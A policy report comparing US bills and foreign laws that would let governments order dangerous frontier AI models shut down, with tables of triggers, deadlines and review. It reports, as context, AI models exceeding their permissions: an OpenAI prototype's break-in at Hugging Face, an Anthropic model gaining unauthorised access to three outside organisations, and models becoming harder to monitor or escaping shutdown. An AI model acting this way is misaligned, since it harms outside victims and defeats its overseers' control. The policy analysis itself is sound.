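The 2027 defence bill isn't law yet. The House version would set up a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The programme would cover a commercial developer's incident only if it involved a system the department was developing, buying or using. The House passed its bill, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, mainly because of disputes over Iran and defence spending, MeriTalk reported. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

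One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) for the 2027 bill would have the Pentagon assess the value of a secure, military-led project to build artificial general intelligence. The project closely resembles the hypothetical one in LaHood's bill, and both include emergency response plans.

| Measure | What the government would get | Who must act | First deadline after enactment | Status |
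|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9477 | Incident reports | Developers that Commerce designates | 180 days, for the rules | In committee |
| S. 2938 | Test results and an oversight plan | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, Energy Department | 90 days, for the programme | In committee |
| S. 5616 | Test results and a power to block release | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, Commerce Department | 180 days, for the office | Expired |
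| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for agents | NIST, federal agencies and contractors | None in the sponsors' release | Introduced |
| H.R. 3919 | A plan against theft | NSA | 90 days, for a first report | Not enacted, but a narrower version is law |
| 2026 NDAA, section 6601 | Security guidance | NSA | None | Law |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1535 | A military plan for advanced AI | Defense Department | April 1, 2026, for the committee | Law |

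### What a response plan needs

Preparing for an AI emergency requires collecting information about AI models and also settling who decides that a report describes an emergency and who takes charge. If Congress passed every pending bill in the table, Commerce would receive incident reports, Energy would receive model weights for testing, NIST would handle standards for agents, and the NSA would handle theft. None of the bills puts one official in charge of a response that involves all four.

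The official in charge would then need to know where the model was running, whom to call at the developer and its cloud hosts, and which hospitals or banks depended on the model. Incident reports under Moran's bill would cover what went wrong and the steps the developer was taking, but wouldn't have to list customers. Officials could collect contact details and customer lists in advance, but would have to keep them current because developers often add customers and move models between data centers.

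The plan also needs to cover what to do if the shutdown fails or a copy of the AI has already escaped. Officials might have to warn network operators and foreign governments, help likely targets repair their software, and ask cloud companies to look for the copy. Most of this requires cooperation rather than legal force. Of these bills, S. 2938 comes closest to such a plan. It would have the Energy Department recommend containment protocols and contingency planning based on its tests.

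Finally, officials and companies have to practise responding to a crisis. An exercise might have revealed the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before September. The government could send a developer a mock order on a Friday evening and time how long it took to stop a test copy, then repeat the exercise with a cloud host that couldn't be reached by phone. Moran's bill doesn't require such exercises, and neither does S. 2938 or H.R. 3919.

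### Preparation and authority

Preparation may be enough when the developer wants to stop the model as much as the government does. OpenAI didn't need an order to shut down its prototype after the Hugging Face break-in. A faster report might have helped other potential victims check their systems, and standards for agents might have limited the damage.

Preparation isn't enough when the developer disagrees that there is an emergency. Results from a government testing programme could have narrowed the June dispute between Commerce and Anthropic, but if Anthropic had still refused to act, someone would have needed the power to decide.

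Good tests also make an emergency power cheaper to use. In the earlier false-alarm example, a better test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the safe models instead of 5 percent, and still caught nine of the dangerous ones, would cut alarms from about 59 to about 19. At $1 billion per order, that would save about $40 billion. An official with the power but no testing programme might have only the worse test, or no test at all.

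Study bills can be useful because preparation takes much longer than signing an order. The Energy Department would need months to hire testers and build secure facilities, and it could do that work while Congress argued about who should hold the shutdown power. The bills may also let Congress look busy while avoiding that decision, since the Pentagon committee has no resources of its own and Congress dropped the playbook's most difficult question.

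The greater risk is that the government would learn of a danger and have no suitable way to act on it. Suppose the Energy Department found in a classified test that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer planned to release the model anyway. Under S. 2938, the department couldn't stop the release. Officials would probably turn to an older law, as Lutnick did in June, though with better evidence than he had. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because an official who receives information from outside assessors and incident reports can issue an order.

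## Powers other countries have enacted

European officials have a statutory power to take a frontier model off the market. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that offer them in Europe. China, South Korea and Vietnam have also enacted laws that let officials suspend AI services or practices. Officials usually have to identify a violation before using these laws, so they may have no power over a dangerous model whose developer has complied.

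### The EU's steps towards a recall

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk, a threshold one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models against theft and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises them.

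Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts may prompt a case by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission appoints the panel's members for two years at a time, and most of them work in universities. They have less reason to please a developer than the FRONTIER Act's assessors, whom the developer would choose. An alert doesn't oblige the AI Office to act, and the office can also act without one.

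Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and other information. *Article 91* requires each request to state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no minimum deadline, so the Commission could ask for an answer within days.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the same text after consulting a board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules. Testers may get the source code, the weights and the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

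Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article requires less evidence for the harshest measure than for a milder one. A court would probably demand strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

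Withdrawal normally means stopping further supply, and recall means disabling what customers already have, although the Act defines both terms only for AI systems, not for models. Either measure would apply only to the European market, so the developer could keep serving American customers and training the model's successor.

The AI Act uses the word "request", but a developer that ignores one faces a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion, the same amount it would owe under the AI Kill Switch Act for defying an order for 75 days. But the Commission can't itself switch off a model, and the AI Act has no prison term for an executive who keeps one running.

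A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding through a formal decision. Under the House bills, such settlements could remain informal.

The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. *Recital 169*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends court review to all the Commission's decisions under the Act. A company normally has two months to sue. Suing doesn't suspend the decision, but a judge can suspend it in an urgent case.

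### How fast the Commission could act

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that developers also have the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. That regulation normally requires officials to give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they act, but in an urgent case they can act first and hear the company afterwards. The Commission could therefore request a withdrawal about two weeks after proposing it, or sooner in an emergency. Fining a company that refused would take longer, because the Commission would have to send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

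The implementing regulation adds a faster route that looks much more like an emergency power. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures "on grounds of urgency", including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and find prima facie (on a first assessment, without a full investigation) that the developer has broken the Act. The clause sets no time limit on the order.

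This power may not survive a legal challenge, because the Commission created it in its own regulation. The AI Act authorised the Commission to set the procedure for evaluations and fines, but doesn't mention interim orders. When EU legislators wanted to give the Commission such powers over large online platforms, they put those powers in the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could cite *Camera Care v Commission* (1980), in which the Court of Justice found an implied power to order interim measures in competition cases.

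The drafting causes two further problems. Article 101 doesn't list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine the developer for the underlying breach instead. The clause also allows interim measures only "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the Commission would lose its fastest power once it opened a formal case.

### The first European cases

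Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. By then, OpenAI was an obvious company to question because of the Hugging Face break-in, and so was Anthropic, because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

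Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor people's use of the models. One question is whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and what the companies have changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

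On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By then, 136 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That delay isn't a fair test of the emergency route, because OpenAI had already shut the prototype down and the Commission had no ongoing danger to stop.

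#### The research exemption

The cases may fail because the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but this exception seems to concern tests that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face break-in had real victims, but OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test.

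The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another approach, which is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Other parts of the Act support this. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a developer must tell the Commission once it knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced. It must also evaluate such a model before releasing it. These duties would make little sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. A developer could answer that a duty to file a notice or run a test doesn't make it liable under the Act when the test goes wrong.

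The exemption fits OpenAI's research prototype well, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The case for exempting GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, because selected partners had had access to it since late June. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the European market by the time of the test, the exemption would no longer apply.

Winning this argument wouldn't give the Commission a way to shut down a model inside a laboratory, because it can't withdraw or recall a product that isn't on the market. After an evaluation, it could ask for better containment to reduce risk. It could also block a launch with an interim order if it found an apparent breach in time. Neither measure clearly gives it the power to halt a training run.

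The Commission also needs people who can recognise a dangerous model. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several advocacy groups complain that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

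### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy acted much faster under a different EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. For a chatbot, a ban works much like a shutdown, because the chatbot has to process what its users type, which often includes personal data, and the company also holds their account details.

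On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure. He cited the breach, inaccurate answers about people, the lack of a legal basis for collecting training data, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

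On April 11 the Garante published the changes it wanted. OpenAI added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, four weeks after going offline. The full investigation ended in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI contested.

The order worked well as a way to make a company negotiate, because OpenAI had a strong reason to act quickly and knew exactly what would get its service back. It was less successful at keeping Italians away from the model. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), two economists at Monash University, found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

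The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese company DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, it asked how the company handled Italians' data and gave it 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30, the Garante banned it from processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who had installed it could reportedly keep using it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone with enough chips could run a copy without sending the company any data.

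Regulators can sometimes use data-protection law to restrict AI training as well. In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and lifted the ban at the end of August after Meta agreed to changes. Such an order restricts only the use of certain data, so a developer could keep training on other material.

These orders have the same weakness as Lutnick's use of export law, because officials have to describe the danger in terms of a statute about something else. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen may still handle personal data lawfully. Italy would also find it harder to repeat the ChatGPT order, because OpenAI now has an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's data protection authority takes the lead. Italy could still act alone in an urgent case, but only within its own territory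 and for at most three months.

### China's service suspensions and network restrictions

Chinese officials can order providers to suspend some AI services because of a risk, without first finding a violation. The power is in Article 21 of the rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates text, images, sound or video. If officials find that a service poses a relatively large information-security risk, they may require the provider to suspend updates, new registrations or other related services, and the provider must fix the problem. The rules also cover companies that supply the underlying technology, so officials could act against a model's developer even if another company ran the chatbot.

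In China, "information security" is a broad term that includes political content. Officials could use the power to stop a chatbot from giving out instructions for a cyberattack, but they could equally use it against a chatbot that criticised the government. The rules set no threshold of deaths or damage that would separate the two cases.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, give officials more conventional powers. Where other laws provide no penalty, officials may warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to correct the problem. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other bodies take technical measures, which usually means blocking it. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the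 Chinese public, which leaves much the same gap as the European law for models that are still in the laboratory.

Under a separate power in the Cybersecurity Law of 2016, the State Council, China's cabinet, may approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to protect national security and public order during a major public-security incident. Such limits could cut off an AI agent that was spreading between computers in one city, but they would also cut off the hospitals and companies there. The law sets no maximum duration for the limits. Before the law existed, Chinese authorities cut most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in 2009.

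A company can challenge a suspension through administrative review or in court, but the suspension normally stays in force during the challenge. Chinese courts also work under Communist Party leadership, so they are a weak check on measures the government considers important to national security.

### South Korea's order to stop a violation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, as Kim reported in *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*. Article 40 lets the Minister of Science and ICT investigate a company after a complaint or on suspicion of certain violations. Officials can demand documents and visit the company's premises. If they find a violation, the minister may order the measures necessary to stop or correct it.

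The order addresses the violation, which may be much narrower than the AI system. If a company has failed to label AI-generated images, it can comply by adding labels. For models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the Act requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks and to maintain a system for responding to incidents. The minister could order a developer that skipped the assessment to carry it out. But if a developer had done everything the Act required and its model still proved dangerous, the minister would have no violation to stop.

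The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (about $20,000), a negligible amount for a large developer. The Act sets no time limit for an order. A company can challenge one in the administrative courts, which may suspend it to prevent irreparable harm.

The ministry has also postponed most enforcement for at least a year. The US International Trade Administration describes a grace period for investigations and fines, with exceptions in unusual cases, and the law firm Shin & Kim says corrective orders are postponed too. The power exists in law, but companies have little reason to expect an order yet.

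Asia Economy, a South Korean newspaper, reported that the ministry added the investigation power in Article 40 late, at a subcommittee meeting in November 2024, and that the clause went through in a day. That speed may help explain why the clause reads like ordinary regulatory enforcement and has no separate procedure for emergencies. Start-ups have since worried about the cost of an investigation, and the government promised exceptions.

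### Vietnam, Japan and temporary blocks elsewhere in Asia

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 1, 2026, has a trigger closer to the AI Kill Switch Act's. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must act urgently to fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. Officials can also require suspension, withdrawal or a new assessment when necessary. The law gives companies time to bring older systems into compliance, but during that period officials can stop a system, even without an incident, if they determine that it risks causing serious damage.

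Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance and advice, but it provides no fines and no power to suspend a system. A developer could ignore the advice, but might then face action under another law or lose government business.

Governments without a comprehensive AI law can still block an AI service quickly. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both governments restored access within weeks after receiving assurances about safeguards. Such a block stops most ordinary users in the country but leaves the model available abroad.

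### British law and the shutdown amendments

Britain has no statute on AI emergencies, but its general emergency law is broad. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of communications. The event must have happened or be about to happen, and existing laws must be too weak or too slow to deal with it.

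These regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property. Ministers could therefore probably order a data center to shut down or seize a model's weights. The regulations must be proportionate. They lapse after 30 days, or earlier if either House of Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones expire, but Parliament must approve those too. The government didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law, so they may be a last resort in practice too.

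Some members of Parliament want a more specific power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems in them, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, from ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the intended threshold as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security.

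Like RAAIA's hardware limits, an order to a data center could stop a stolen or self-copied model. But under the amendment, ministers would have to write regulations before the power existed. If they hadn't done so before an emergency, using the Civil Contingencies Act would probably be faster.

The bill reached the House of Lords on June 17, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed similar powers there. Members of the Lords were still submitting amendments in late August, and neither shutdown proposal appears to have become law.

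### Canada's lapsed stop order

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which never became law, is the foreign text that most resembles the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Section 17 would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact system" to stop using it or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm".

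The Canadian bill required no violation or past incident to trigger an order, which would have covered internal use as well as sales. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. A serious risk to one person might have been enough to trigger an order, a threshold far below those in the FRONTIER Act. Section 17 set no expiry date for the order and didn't require a hearing first. The minister could have filed the order with the Federal Court to make it enforceable like a court order.

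The bill left the meaning of "high-impact system" largely to later regulations, so companies couldn't tell from the text whether an order might apply to them. The government proposed a more specific list in 2023, but the bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills.

The table sets the main powers beside the parts of an emergency statute. "None set" means that the law itself gives no maximum duration.

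| Power | Trigger | Measure | Speed | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | Measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | About two weeks, less if urgent | None set | Court of Justice |
| EU, interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | Keep a model off the market | At once | None set | Court of Justice |
| EU data-protection law, as Italy used it | Suspected breach of data law | Stop processing personal data | Ten days after the ChatGPT bug, two days after the questions to DeepSeek | None set, or three months if another country leads | National courts |
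| China, deep synthesis rules | Relatively large information-security risk | Suspend updates, registrations or services | At once | None set | Administrative review and courts, both weak |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Major public-security incident | Limit communications in one area | After State Council approval | "Temporary", none set | Little in practice |
| South Korea, Article 40 | Violation of the AI Basic Act | Stop or correct the violation | After an investigation | None set | Administrative courts |
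| Vietnam, AI law | Serious incident | Suspend, withdraw or reassess a system | At once | None set | Administrative complaint and courts |
| UK, Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage that other laws can't meet in time | Almost anything an Act could do | At once | 30 days, with a vote within seven | Parliament and courts |
| UK, Sobel amendment (proposal) | AI security or operational emergency | Shut down data centers or AI systems | After ministers make regulations | Left to the regulations | Left to the regulations |
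| Canada, section 17 (lapsed bill) | Serious risk of imminent harm | Stop using or offering a system | At once | None set | Federal Court |

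## Why no such power has become US law

Canada's proposed stop order lapsed when the parliamentary session ended, and both House bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce the same texts that day, but each bill would get a new number and start again in committee.

### From the June draft to the July bills

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group already thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

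The draft included no emergency power. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) lists its main provisions on catastrophic risk as public safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and a larger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Bullock thought a developer might be free to ignore an auditor who found its precautions inadequate.

Seven weeks later the sponsors took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft, tightened them and added section 8, the emergency power. They also cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours and extended the basic duties to developers with no revenue. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), covers the audits and incident reports but doesn't mention the emergency power. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited OpenAI's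 escaped models. But the bill's drafting stamp is dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters had probably written section 8 before the disclosure. The June export-control order seems more likely to have prompted the section, since the "exclusive means" clause would limit any repeat of that order.

Lieu told CNBC on August 6 that Congress had to get his bill "across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). As of early December, neither House bill appears to have had a hearing, a committee vote or a Senate companion.

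The annual defence bill offered another route, and some senators tried to use it for a different AI measure, an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026) reported the attempt in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Such an exemption could help companies regulate themselves, because competitors that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. No amendment containing either bill's emergency power appears to have surfaced.

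### Time and committees

In mid-September, seven weeks before the midterm elections, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he didn't see a solution ready for a vote. He pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several Senate Republicans said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

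Congress did find time for other complicated legislation. On December 3 President Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for pipelines, power plants and other infrastructure. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026) credits the committee's Republicans with working on it "throughout this Congress". The FRONTIER Act is before the same committee, but it was only 135 days old on December 5, and members spent much of that time on summer recess or campaigning.

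A shortage of time therefore explains fairly well why the July bills hadn't passed by December, but not why no such power became law in the two years before that. The Center for AI Policy published RAAIA in April 2024, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced it.

Divided committee jurisdiction is a weaker explanation. The U.S. House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and the AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act, which falls mainly under a third, so combining the bills would require several chairs to agree. But Moran's incident-reporting bill went to only one committee and hasn't advanced either, while the House Science Committee approved its AI research bill, H.R. 9363, within a week of its introduction. How much the chairs want a bill seems to matter more than how many of them must agree to it.

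### The fight over state law

For more than a year, congressional debate about AI has centred on whether federal law should displace state law. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyses a version that would have lasted ten years without providing federal rules to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

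Republican leaders tried again that December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that they had asked for too much by opening with a blanket moratorium and no strong federal alternative. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House's reasoning that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security.

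According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in the June draft in return for federal oversight. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

Commentators disagreed about how many laws that covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that several recent state measures would survive, including Illinois's new law on frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said the draft could displace the Illinois law and its counterparts in California and New York.

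Bullock expected courts to look at a state law's effect rather than its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law shielded from such state rules. A child-safety rule for chatbots could fail the same way if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock therefore thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, although he considered its federal framework the best anyone had proposed.

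Opposition to the draft came from several directions. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", the Washington Examiner reported. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The House Democratic Commission on AI said it didn't meet "the enormity of the moment". Lieu, the lead sponsor of one of the two emergency bills, co-chairs that commission, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The draft that the commission criticised was the forerunner of the other bill.

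The July bill narrowed preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In September, Roll Call reported that preemption still made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, but the article described a three-year block on laws about AI development, which fits the June draft better. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Cruz, who chairs the committee, was working on a separate AI bill with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They hadn't released its text, and Cruz asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?"

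#### What the states settled on

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, release information about new models and report serious safety incidents. The Illinois bill also requires outside audits. None of the three gives the government the power to order a model's shutdown.

Two of the states had considered stronger measures. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law left out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement. New York legislators first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

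Transparency laws were easier to pass because they leave decisions about a model to its developer, but they can achieve very little. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory, general safety plan. In Illinois, the developer pays its auditor and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so he expects auditors to compete by being lenient.

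These laws gave Congress text to copy, and some of the June draft's transparency provisions are almost identical to SB 53's. Congress has no such model for an emergency power. Members can't look at how one has worked in a state like California, and a cautious member may not want the first test to be national.

#### How much preemption explains

Preemption probably slowed the FRONTIER Act, but it may not explain why the AI Kill Switch Act hasn't moved either, since Rep. Lieu's office describes nothing in that bill about displacing state law. Congress could also pass section 8 of the FRONTIER Act by itself, without deciding who should regulate safety reports.

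The dispute may still indirectly hold back a separate emergency bill. Republicans who want preemption have a reason not to pass popular safety measures separately, because they could offer those measures to Democrats in exchange for supporting preemption. But no member appears to have given this as a reason for delaying either bill.

### Companies and their money

The leading developers disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Under the blueprint OpenAI published on June 2, Congress would base a national framework on the three state laws and then preempt the states. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline.

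Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concluded that this check would be only as strong as the center's ability to finish its work on time. Khan also warned that if Congress displaced the state laws before the center had working methods, there would be a period with no effective rules at either level. Definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

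Anthropic published a different plan eight days after OpenAI's. It proposed a testing regime similar to the one in aviation, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Reversing a release comes close to an emergency order, but under Anthropic's plan it depends on a failed test.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, attacked the June draft because audits and data-sharing might expose trade secrets. Its complaint didn't concern emergency orders, which the draft didn't include. OpenAI hadn't responded to a request for comment on the AI Kill Switch Act by the time of a press report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

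Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes separate state rules and wants a national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

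Industry money may have discouraged some members from sponsoring a strong bill, and a member who feared a hostile advertising campaign would be unlikely to admit it. But the industry's main request was preemption, and its allies in Congress failed to pass it in both July and December 2025. Those defeats make it hard to believe that Congress simply does what the industry asks, though they don't prove that lobbying hasn't hurt the emergency bills, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. No major developer appears to have campaigned publicly against either emergency power.

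### Leaders who doubt the danger

Speaker Mike Johnson has more influence than anyone else over which bills reach the House floor. In September he said that the tech industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said that companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that the United States would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. An order against one dangerous model is much narrower than a moratorium, but Johnson didn't endorse a narrower power.

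Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call. If he vetoed an emergency bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. That is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so many Republicans would have to vote against a president of their own party.

Both men spoke about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which evidently hadn't changed their minds. Other Republicans were more worried. Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax", though he still wanted industry to design the rules before Congress put some of them into law. Moran, Obernolte, Houchin and Scott Franklin had all sponsored an emergency bill. Some Democratic leaders were also interested. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example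 of what Democrats were doing on AI.

Public opposition can't explain why the bills failed. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September Politico poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But a poll like this doesn't measure whether people would change their vote over the issue. If they wouldn't, a Speaker can ignore a popular bill.

The bills' organised support is also narrow. All the groups that Rep. Lieu's office lists as endorsing the AI Kill Switch Act work mainly on AI policy or the dangers of advanced technology. None is a developer, union, hospital association or bank, although either an AI attack or a sudden shutdown might harm hospitals and banks.

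### An executive with other means

Trump gave another reason for Congress to do nothing. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote. His administration had taken two models offline in June and persuaded OpenAI to limit a third without a new statute.

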